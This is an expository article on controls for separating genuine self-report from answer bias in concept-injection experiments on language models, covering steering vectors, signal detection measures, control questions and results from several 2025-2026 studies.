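# Controls for telling self-knowledge from answer bias in studies of perturbed language models

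## What an injection experiment measures

Concept injection tests whether a large language model can report on its own internal state. Researchers add a known pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, ask the model whether it detects anything, and compare the answer with what they did. Self-reports, meaning a model's answers to questions about its own internal state or behaviour, are otherwise hard to check. Models learn from human text full of talk about inner life, so a fluent self-report proves little, and researchers ordinarily have no independent record of the state that the model claims to describe. An injection supplies that record. However, the altered activity also goes on to produce the answer, so the alteration may push the model towards the right answer without the model having any access to what happened.

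### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities that sum cancels, which leaves

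ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) = z(yes) − z(no)

The left side is the log odds of "yes" against "no". The right side is the yes/no logit difference, which many of these experiments measure directly. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a detection question without injecting anything. They found a difference of −3.96, which gives "yes" about 1.9% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

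The same change in logits can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 3 to that difference raises the share of "yes" to 28%. Adding 3 to a question that starts at −10, as a question with an obviously false premise might, raises the share from 0.005% to only 0.09%, so the model still answers "no" practically every time. Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy*, therefore argues for comparing logit differences rather than counting answers. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* adds that the logit difference shows a push too weak to change the answer.

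The model computes its logits with a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each token position has a vector, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. Layers can also use the residual streams of earlier positions, which is how the start of a prompt influences the end. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary to get the logits.

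Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at a middle layer affects the output both through the later layers that process it and directly, by passing straight through to the output. Ignoring the rescaling, the direct route shifts the yes/no logit difference by α(w_yes − w_no)·v regardless of the question, where v is the added vector, α is its strength, and w_yes and w_no are the unembedding matrix rows for the two words.

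### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic. To get a vector for "dust", the experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and records the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. The experimenter then does the same for 100 baseline words such as "jackets" and "gondolas", and subtracts their average:

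v(dust) = h(dust) − mean of h(b) over the baseline words b

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common, leaving a steering vector that roughly represents what is particular to dust. For abstract concepts such as betrayal, Hahami and colleagues instead average over 20 sentences that express the concept and subtract the average over 20 that express a contrasting concept.

An injected vector matches its named concept only roughly. *Who else is steering* points out that the vector depends on the baseline words as well as on the concept, so a different baseline gives a different vector under the same name. Lindsey concedes that a vector may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one. When a model names the wrong concept, the error may therefore be partly due to the label.

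Injection is a single addition, which Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write as

h′ = h + αv

at a chosen layer and chosen token positions. The multiplier α is the injection strength. Low strengths tend to leave the model denying that anything happened, and high ones produce garbled text, so researchers sweep over strengths and layers to find a usable window. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and had most success with 2 and 4. Lederman and Mahowald used 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B and 7 to 10 for Llama 3.1 405B. Hahami and colleagues first rescale every vector to length one, which makes α the length of the addition itself. A strength of 4 in one study thus has no fixed relation to a strength of 4 in another.

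### One trial

The standard trial opens with a message from a researcher who claims to be able to access the model's internals and inject "thoughts" into it. The researcher says this will happen on half of the trials and that the other half are controls. The model's turn contains only "Ok." The researcher then announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. On an injection trial, the experimenter starts adding the vector at the line break before "Trial 1" and, in Lindsey's version, keeps adding it while the model writes its answer. On a control trial, the text is the same but no vector is added.

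The answer contains two claims, one that an injection took place (detection) and one naming the concept (identification). Lindsey has another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade each response, and counts a success only if the response is coherent, claims detection and names the right concept. The claim of detection must come before the concept word, since a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

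Other groups use different scoring rules, which can change the reported percentages. Lederman and Mahowald grade detection and identification separately and exclude garbled or off-topic responses from the denominator, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures, so the same behaviour can produce a higher rate under Lederman and Mahowald's rule. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, add a measure called forced identification, in which they write the beginning of the model's answer, up to the point where the concept should come, and let the model finish. This separates the model's ability to name the concept from its tendency to claim detection. For the detection question, Hahami and colleagues measure the yes/no logit difference at the first position of the answer instead of using graders.

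### Hit rate, false-positive rate and criterion

A detection rate means nothing by itself, because a model that always answers "yes" detects every injection. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no reports of faint stimuli, deals with this by treating the observer as having some amount of evidence on each trial and answering "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers when the signal is there. The false-positive rate F is the share when it is not. From these two rates come sensitivity, which is how far apart the evidence lies on the two kinds of trial, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

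d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A positive c means a bias against answering "yes". The four models in this table are invented, and each has 100 trials of each kind.

| Model | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
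| A | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 0.00 | −1.64 |
| D | 37 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.33 |

A and B separate the two kinds of trial about equally well, although A has many more hits because B reports a change less readily. C has the most hits and no sensitivity. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, scores models by d′ because a model that reports a change on every trial gets d′ = 0. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B behaved like C before the training that turns it into an assistant. It claimed detection on 42.3% of injection-free trials and about 40% of injection trials. They credit a model with introspective awareness only where its detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate, so this model does not qualify.

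Assistant models are usually at the other extreme, with few or no false alarms. Lindsey saw none in 100 injection-free trials with any of the production Claude models, and Lederman and Mahowald saw none in 30 trials with Qwen and none in 50 with Llama. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence. An observed rate of zero also weakens the analysis, because z(0) is minus infinity and the researcher has to substitute some small rate by convention. With F fixed at that rate, d′ and c both depend only on the hit rate and no longer carry separate information. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse problem in a different task, where hit rates were near 100% and differences in d′ reflected only how often each model gave false alarms.

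### Why injection-free trials are not enough

A larger problem is that the formulas assume the observer's criterion, meaning how ready the observer is to say "yes", is the same on trials with and without the stimulus. This is reasonable in a vision experiment, where a faint flash of light gives the observer evidence but does not change that readiness. An injection acts directly on the observer, in this case the model, so it may supply evidence and shift the criterion at the same time.

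Let the evidence average 0 without an injection and s with one, with a spread of 1 in both cases. Let the model answer "yes" above a threshold k₀ when nobody has perturbed it and above k₁ when somebody has. Then z(F) = −k₀ and z(H) = s − k₁, and so

d′ = s + (k₀ − k₁)

The measured sensitivity is the true sensitivity plus the amount by which the injection lowers the threshold. Model D in the table could have s = 2 and a fixed threshold, or equally s = 0 and a threshold that drops by 2 under injection. Running more injection-free trials cannot distinguish these cases, because the false-positive rate gives only k₀, the threshold without injection. The bias in question would appear in k₁, the threshold under injection, which those trials do not measure.

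Steering can move a criterion. Dong and colleagues studied models deciding whether a task called for a tool, and steered each model with a direction taken from its own activations. In Mistral-24B, the share of cases in which the model called the tool rose from 37% to 55%, the criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy fell slightly. They chose the direction for this purpose, so the result does not show that a vector for "dust" would do the same.

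Lederman and Mahowald kept the framing of the standard trial, including the announcement about half the trials, but asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model always answered no without an injection, but with one at layer 30 and strength 6, it answered yes in 16.3% of its coherent responses. This is well below the 30% to 60% rate at which it claimed to detect injected thoughts at comparable settings, so the bias toward yes on the cow question does not fully account for those claims. Still, the zero rate from injection-free trials is the wrong baseline to subtract. The comparison needs a false-positive rate for the perturbed model, which researchers can measure by keeping the injection and changing the question. Lindsey had also done this, with 20 unrelated questions whose right answer is no.

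### Self-knowledge, answer bias and the named controls

In these experiments, a report shows self-knowledge if one part of the model's computation detects what is happening in another part and the report expresses the result. A report shows answer bias if the injection changes it without any such detection. The injection changes the answer in both cases, so a causal link between the model's state and its report is not enough to distinguish them.

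Ferrara makes nearly the same distinction, between "second-order access" and "first-order leakage". Access in this sense does not require consciousness. Even a learned association between a kind of disturbance and the word "yes" would qualify, provided it carries information about the disturbance. Ferrara also describes a third possibility, in which the injection distorts how the model interprets the question, so that it answers a slightly different one. Under the definitions above, this is also answer bias, because nothing has read the state. The simplest form of answer bias is yes-bias, a shift towards "yes" whatever the question.

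Each control below holds most of the trial fixed and changes or measures one part of it. Some come from general practice in testing language models. For example, *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) varies how the letters A, B and C are matched to three roles, so that a model's bias toward one letter cancels out across the six possible assignments.

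| Control | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Control question | Asks, under the same injection, a question whose right answer does not depend on the injection. |
| Answer entropy | Measures in bits how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. |
| Label aliasing | Replaces a meaningful answer word with an arbitrary string whose meaning the prompt defines. |
| Synonym label | Offers a different word with the same meaning as the answer option. |
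| Letter randomisation | Changes from trial to trial which letter, number or position stands for which answer. |
| Comprehension control | Checks that the perturbed model still understands the question, the labels and the task. |
| Timing of the perturbation | Stops the injection before the model reads the question or writes the answer. |
| Source test | Asks the model to tell a change in its own activations from a change in the text it was given. |
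| Content test | Checks whether the report follows the particular concept injected or only the fact that something is unusual. |
| Self-prediction | Has the model forecast its own answer or behaviour, and compares the forecast with one from an outside observer. |

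## Three explanations of a correct self-report

A correct report of an injection has at least three possible explanations. The model may have limited access to its own internal state. The injection may push the answer towards "yes" whatever the question, which is answer bias. Or the model may detect that something is odd but not what or where it is, which is generic anomaly detection. Researchers sometimes combine these explanations. Hahami and colleagues explain yes/no detection by answer bias but credit the same model with partial introspection on other tasks. Lederman and Mahowald regard anomaly detection as a form of introspection.

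### Limited internal access

Lindsey defends a modest version of the access view. He argues that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that this awareness fails more often than it works. He leaves subjective experience aside.

"Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" sets four criteria for a self-description to count as introspective: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Accuracy means that the description is true. Grounding means that the description causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to say so is accurate but not grounded. Internality means that this influence does not run through text the model has already written. A model steered to keep returning to one subject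 may recognize the pattern from its own earlier sentences, as any reader could, and that would not meet this criterion. Metacognitive representation means that the model has internally registered a fact about its state, such as the presence of an unusual thought, before or while reporting it.

Concept injection establishes grounding, because the experimenter changes the state and sees the answer change. Requiring the model to claim detection before it produces the concept word supports internality. For the metacognitive criterion, Lindsey asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, rather than what it is thinking about. If a model has been stimulated to say "love", the answer "I am thinking about love" could be that tendency expressed in a natural sentence. A vector for love favours the word "love", but there is no obvious reason for it to favour "yes", so a "yes" seems to require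 a further step in which the model has registered something about the thought. Lindsey concedes that this evidence is indirect and that he has not found the metacognitive representation itself.

He ran the standard trial on nine production Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and on unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 reached its 20% with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. In some failed trials, the concept still visibly affected the text. With the vector for "ocean" injected, the model produced a denial of any injected thought, followed by a remark that the ocean remained calm. Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so the 20% is the best of many small samples and probably somewhat high.

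Lindsey also tested whether the vector simply pushes the model to mention the vector's concept, with claiming a detection being the easiest way to do so. His revised prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still claimed detection in 9 of 50 trials (18%). That result is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%, so it is evidence against a collapse in the detection rate but not against a moderate drop.

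The vector's direction matters as well as its size. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then the model noticed them in 9 of 100 trials. The prompt matters too. When Lindsey dropped the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. The absence of false positives under the standard prompt therefore does not extend to every question about the model's state.

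### The circuit behind detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes a fuller case for access, because Macar and colleagues could examine the model's internals. They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time (garlic every time) and never detected 63 others, including silk.

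Three versions of the prompt gave moderate detection and no false positives: the original, one offering a free choice of concept, and one telling the model that injections were rare and that it should be conservative. A version that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept also gave no false positives. Two other versions, one hinting at what an injection might feel like and one simply asking about anything unusual, raised false positives and lowered detection. The zero false-positive rate holds for trials labelled 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report apples.

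The ability depends on training after pre-training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-positive rate. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one, it was 9.8 points above it. The researchers then ran their own DPO on the fine-tuned checkpoint with 5,000 pairs, and the gap was 14.4 points. Randomly swapping the better and worse answers within pairs reduced the gap to 0.6 points, and swapping them in every pair made it −21.8 points.

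Raising or lowering a threshold shared by both kinds of trial can change the size of the gap between hits and false positives but not its sign, so it cannot produce this reversal. Preference training must therefore have changed either the evidence or how an injection moves the threshold, but we cannot tell which from the rates alone.

Macar and colleagues also tested the simplest form of answer bias, in which some concept vectors point towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts, subtracted one vector from the other and injected the difference in both directions. Reversing the vector reverses any push along a fixed "yes" direction, so at most one of the two injections could favour "yes" in this way. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts.

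To trace the route from injection to answer, they used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of a layer's feed-forward computation that split it into interpretable features. The route has two stages:

1. Soon after the injection layer, very many features respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different ones. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers.
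2. In later layers, a much smaller set of features promotes the answer "no" when nothing has happened. These are the gates. The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to say "yes".

Resetting the top 200 gates to their injection-free values during injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection runs into injection-free runs made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Intervening on the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no comparable effect. The main gate hardly shows this pattern in the base model, which fits the finding that the ability to detect injections arises in later training.

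These results rule out the possibility that the vector acts only by directly promoting the word "yes". They do not fully rule out answer bias, because the gates seem to be general machinery for saying no. In ordinary text, the main gate feature is most active around phrases such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO". If an injection switches off a general tendency to say no, the model may also become more likely to say yes to other questions, which control questions can test.

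Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar separation of roles in a task without yes-or-no answers. They injected a vector at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and had the model choose a token's label or "none". Three smaller models picked the right token on 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Thirty-two attention heads, which carry information between token positions, largely controlled whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported.

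The researchers then combined internal signals from two runs that had injections at different tokens. The model usually reported the location from the run that supplied the later heads' signals. Restoring the 32 earlier heads to their state without an injection suppressed position reports, even when the later heads still carried the location. Macar and colleagues had found no individual attention head that mattered much in Gemma3-27B. Both findings can be right because the models differ and a yes/no question does not require the model to locate anything.

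### Better sensitivity or a looser criterion

Macar and colleagues argue that models can detect more than they ordinarily report. Developers train assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this training could suppress true reports. To test this, the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B. This direction in the model's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives refusals. At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injection trials in which the model claimed detection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

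They describe this as an increase in true detection, which they score as the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. That difference can grow even when only the criterion changes. The formulas for d′ and c separate sensitivity from the criterion, but they require a false-positive rate above zero for the original model. The table gives results for three possible values of the true rate, which is unknown.

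| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, if the true rate is 1% | 1% | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Original model, if the true rate is 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Original model, if the true rate is 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Refusal direction removed | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion falls sharply under every assumption. Whether sensitivity rises, stays level or falls depends on the true original false-positive rate, which nobody has measured. If that rate is about 0.12%, sensitivity stays level and the whole 53-point gain in detection comes from the looser criterion. Showing that the rate is below 0.12% would take about 2,500 injection-free trials with no false positives.

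The rate at which the model named the right concept also favours the looser criterion. Among trials in which the model claimed detection, it named the right concept in 43% before the ablation and 38% after, so the additional claims were no better informed than the old ones. Removing a random direction of matched size brought no general improvement, but this does not settle the question, since a strict criterion here would itself be a tendency to deny internal states. Macar and colleagues also trained five models to prefer answers that affirm internal states. Detection rose in most of them and false positives stayed near zero, but relaxing a very strict criterion would also produce this result.

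A second way to raise detection is to add a trained bias vector on every trial. The researchers trained it on 400 concepts so that the model would report and name an injection when there was one and deny it otherwise. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7, still with no false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it cannot indicate which trials had an injection, so the model must already have carried that information.

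A looser criterion probably explains part of this gain too. The vector contains a general "YES" component, and Macar and colleagues describe the vector's main effect as a more assertive style of reporting. It also made the model worse at the related task of recognising when someone else had inserted text as its reply. Hits fell from 36.3% to 16.1% and false alarms from 5.6% to 3.1%, which lowers d′ from 1.24 to 0.88. However, forced identification, which does not depend on willingness to claim detection, rose by 21.9 points. Since the training targets included the concept's name, the vector may simply have taught the model to name concepts better.

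A study with a measurable false-positive rate gives a clearer answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability of "yes" directly from the logits of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under a plain prompt, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With an added document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the figures were 0.8% and 39.9%. Treated as false-positive and hit rates, these give a rise in d′ from about 0.1 to 2.2, far more than the same shift in criterion across both conditions could produce. However, the document may have changed how strongly the injection pushes the model towards "yes", which would also appear as sensitivity in d′.

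Dong and colleagues avoid the problem of zero rates by giving each question an evidence score and fitting a curve to the share of "yes" answers as the score rises. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses from "no" to "yes" measures the criterion. In an injection experiment, injection strength could serve as the evidence score. The fit would still need control questions at each strength, because a stronger injection may also increase the bias.

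### Answer bias

A correct self-report could come from answer bias. The model answers "no" by default, but the correct answer on an injection trial is "yes", so anything that weakens the default will look like detection. The injection might favour affirmative words, or it might make the model less certain of everything, which also raises the probability of the less likely answer. Lindsey identifies both as uninteresting explanations that his control has to exclude.

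On this view, the injection pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question, and its answer about injected thoughts is correct only because the experimenter chose a question whose correct answer is "yes". Hahami and colleagues hold that this accounts for all of the apparent yes/no detection in Llama-3.1-8B, where the injection shifted answers to factual questions just as much. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also treats yes/no detection as confounded in small models, and instead uses tasks where a general preference for "yes" cannot help.

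*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* connects the problem to causal bypassing, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett's term for an intervention that causes an accurate report without acting through the reported state. The clearest example is naming the concept. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model may say "bread" without having examined anything. All three views accept this, so the dispute centres on detection.

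Answer bias is also a simpler explanation than self-knowledge, because it requires only that a disturbed computation drift from its usual answer. Self-knowledge would require a mechanism for detecting injections. Nobody injected concepts into these models during training, so training never directly rewarded detection, and Lindsey acknowledges that such a mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

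Morris and Plunkett nevertheless consider detection the best available protection against bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection. If answer bias is the explanation, there must be a reason why so many unrelated vectors favour "yes". One possible reason, suggested by the gates, is that "no" is a trained default that the model must actively maintain, so many different disturbances could disrupt it and shift the answer towards "yes".

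The bias explanation is weakest when the answer is not a yes or a no. A uniform push towards "yes" cannot help a model identify which of ten sentences the experimenter altered, or which of two injections was stronger. Hahami and colleagues found that models beat chance on both tasks, and therefore accept partial introspection. A broader notion of bias might still cover such cases. Zou and colleagues found that the attention heads that select a position attend to the token just after the injected one, and that redirecting their attention often changes the answer accordingly. Perhaps a disturbed token attracts attention and the model copies the nearby label. But this process carries information about where the disturbance is, so anyone who calls it bias can no longer claim that the question is incidental.

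### Generic anomaly detection

Proponents of the anomaly view accept that the model responds to something real, but dispute how much it knows about it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey compares injection trials only with normal trials. In these trials, the model's state is unusual only when its activations have been altered, and always when they have, so accuracy cannot show whether the model is reporting the alteration or the unusual state.

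They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the test must require privileged access, meaning information about the model's state that an observer of its inputs does not have. Injection experiments meet this condition because the text is the same with and without the injection. Second, the report must come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations instead of merely using them.

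Singh and colleagues compare language models with computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. A language model uses its hidden states in everything it does, including classifying the sentiment of a review, which nobody calls introspection. Singh and colleagues then imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a state vector exceeds some threshold. The rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring the state as such, and its output would look the same as that of a model that did monitor itself.

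Lederman and Mahowald also arrive at anomaly detection, but by a different route. They hypothesize that detection is content-agnostic. The model registers that something unusual has happened, and when it then names the right concept, that is because steered models tend to talk about the concept that steers them. The hypothesis predicts that wrong guesses will be words the model favours anyway, unrelated to the injected concept, and in their data the most common wrong guess was "apple". They compare this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human self-report. On their reading, people do detect an anomaly in their own processing and then make up an explanation of its content.

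Lindsey had already suggested an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism behind his results. He adds that it could not be entirely crude, because what counts as a normal activation depends on the prompt. The model would have to compare its activations with those that are normal for the context. Some concepts also go undetected at strengths where others are detected, so the detector may cover only certain directions.

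Those who hold this view disagree about what it implies. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that their models can introspect. Zou and colleagues, who do not hold the view, deny that anomaly detection is a rival to introspection. They argue that noticing an internal change meets Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded and internal and that the change does not produce the answer by itself. Singh and colleagues think this standard is too weak, though they say that Lindsey never claimed the strong notion they are criticising.

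Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. On a loose definition of self-knowledge, even a norm-threshold rule inside a model would count. Singh and colleagues require more, and they acknowledge that even passing their harder test would not establish self-knowledge in their stricter sense without evidence about the model's internal organisation. Behavioural evidence can still settle narrower questions, such as whether the model's signal carries the content or location of the change, and whether the model can distinguish a change in its activations from a strange prompt.

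### Where the predictions differ

The table gives each view in its plain form. Limited access here means that the model has access to some of the state's content and to the fact that the change was internal. Anomaly detection means that it has a single alarm, which indicates only that something is unusual.

| Test | Limited internal access | Answer bias | Generic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
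| Unrelated question with the right answer "no", under the same injection | Answer stays at "no" | Answer moves towards "yes" as much as on the detection question | Answer stays at "no" |
| Arbitrary labels in place of "yes" and "no" | Report follows the meaning the prompt gives the labels | Correct reports disappear, unless the vector happens to favour the right label | Report follows the meaning the prompt gives the labels |
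| Choosing which of ten sentences received the injection | Better than chance | Chance | Chance |
| Wrong guesses about the concept | Often related to the injected concept | No firm prediction | The model's favourite words, whatever the injection |
| Injection stops before the question | Detection and naming can both survive | Detection weakens or disappears | Detection survives and naming gets worse |
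| Strange prompt without an injection | Model denies an injection | No false report, unless the prompt itself favours "yes" | Model reports an injection |
| Random vector of the same size | Detection depends on whether the model can read that direction | Detection depends on how the vector affects "yes" and "no" | Detection about as frequent as with a concept vector |

Looser versions of each explanation don't make all of these predictions. An anomaly detector that works separately at each token could locate an injection, so success with ten sentences is evidence against a single alarm for the whole prompt, but not against anomaly detection in general. A detector tuned to particular directions could miss random vectors, as Opus 4.1 mostly did. Stopping the injection removes its direct effect on the answer, but answer bias can persist because later tokens draw on the altered residual streams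 of earlier ones.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A model may have some real evidence of an injection, while the injection also lowers its threshold for reporting one. The mixture can change with the model, the layer and the injection strength. Lederman and Mahowald found that at some layers in Qwen, the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, while at other layers it was not. A control therefore bears on a detection result only if it uses the same model, vectors, layer and strength.

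## Does an injection make the model say yes to anything?

Control trials use the same vector, layer and strength as the detection trial, but with a question like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The correct answer has to be "no" so that it matches the model's usual answer to the detection question and a push towards "yes" shows up as a mistake.

Write Δ(q) for the change that an injection makes to the yes/no logit difference on question q. The quantity of interest is

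net signal = Δ(detection question) − Δ(control question)

If the injection only pushes the model towards "yes", the two terms are equal and the net signal is zero. If the model also responds to the injection itself, the net signal is positive. The subtraction assumes that a bias would shift the answers to both questions by the same amount, and most of the difficulty with control questions comes from that assumption.

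Lindsey ran this control on Claude Opus 4.1 with 20 questions. Ten are factual, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and ten are about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections did not increase the number of affirmative answers, though Lindsey only counted answers and did not compare logit differences. As the injection strength rose, the model mentioned the injected concept more often, and at high strengths it stopped giving a clear yes or no. At strength 2, one of the two best strengths for detection, its answers stayed coherent.

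*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, includes a similar control with 100 factual questions. In the main model, injections never turned a correct "no" into a "yes". Other models said yes to at most 8% of the questions under a concept injection, compared with 5% to 10% without an injection or with a random vector. The study included Gemma3-27B, in which Macar and colleagues had found gates that promote "no" until an injection suppresses them. If those gates controlled every "no" the model gives, injections should have changed its factual answers too.

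### A near-perfect match in Llama

The strongest evidence for yes-bias comes from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hahami and colleagues told the model that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and added the vector only at that sentence's tokens. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They ran the model 4,000 times, once for each combination of eight layers, five strengths, ten vectors and ten sentences.

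They scored each run after subtracting the baseline logit difference of −3.96, measured without an injection. With the injection at layer 0 and strength 5, this adjusted detection accuracy reached 97.3%. That figure apparently counts how often the injection raised the logit difference above the baseline, not how often the model favoured "yes". The injection raised the difference by 3.19 on average, from −3.96 to −0.77. At −0.77, "yes" has about 32% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so on average the model still leaned towards "no".

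Hahami and colleagues then repeated the injections with control questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. At layer 0 and strength 5, the control shift was +3.22, slightly more than the detection shift. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the net signal averaged −0.01 logits with a spread of 0.03. The table gives some of their averages over the five strengths.

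| Injection layer | Detection shift | Control shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 20 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Hahami and colleagues measured both the control shift and the detection shift from a baseline without an injection. This is the right comparison because it measures how far the injection moved each answer, not where each answer ended up. But they give the baseline value only for the detection question, and they don't state how many control questions they averaged.

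The table also shows that the answers to the two questions move together at every layer. From layer 8 onwards, the average injection moved both answers towards "no", so "yes-bias" is a poor name for most of what they found.

Layer also matters when comparing Llama with Claude. Of the layers tested in Llama, layer 20 of 32 is nearest to the depth where Opus 4.1 detected injections best. Llama's detection accuracy at that layer was at chance at every injection strength, so there was no apparent detection for a bias to explain.

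The match is surprisingly close. A vector acting directly on the output would shift both questions equally, but here the vector was applied only to the tokens of an earlier sentence. It could affect the answer only through attention and the later layers, which were also processing the question. Its effect would normally differ at least somewhat between two questions this different.

Tests of other models have not found as exact a match. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* comes closest. It injected a vector for text in capital letters into Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, and compared the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" The two questions gave curves of the same shape when plotted against injection strength, and the same pattern across layers. At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes to the detection question and no to the control, so it would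 have appeared to pass a test run only at that strength. The vector was injected at the last token, where it could affect the output directly.

A reader who repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2 models got mixed results. Injecting a vector for "logic" into the 27-billion-parameter version moved the answer to the detection question to "yes", while the control answer stayed below its baseline. Injecting a vector for "water" changed both answers to "yes". These are single examples, but they suggest that the amount of bias depends on the vector as well as the model.

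The blogger vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, found that an injection into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the probability of "yes" much more on the detection question than on factual control questions. The injection covered an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before the question. With a vector for "cat" and a long prompt explaining how introspection might work, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.757% to 53.1% on the detection question. With the same prompt and injection, it rose from 0.001% to 0.005% on the control questions. In logits, these shifts are about 5.0 and 1.6, so the injection also pushed the model towards "yes" on the control questions, but only about a third as much. The second shift is a rough estimate because the probabilities are so heavily rounded.

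Ferrara describes the shift towards affirmative answers as a general confound of yes/no detection, and every such experiment has to check for it. But the evidence that it explains the whole effect comes from a few small models, and researchers should not extend the Llama result to larger models without running the control on them.

### One set of figures, two conclusions

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain again report the results of the Llama experiment, this time to more decimal places, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average net signal of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. The model, layers and strengths are the same as before, so this appears to be the earlier result and not an independent replication. In the main text, they again conclude that yes-bias explains the whole detection signal.

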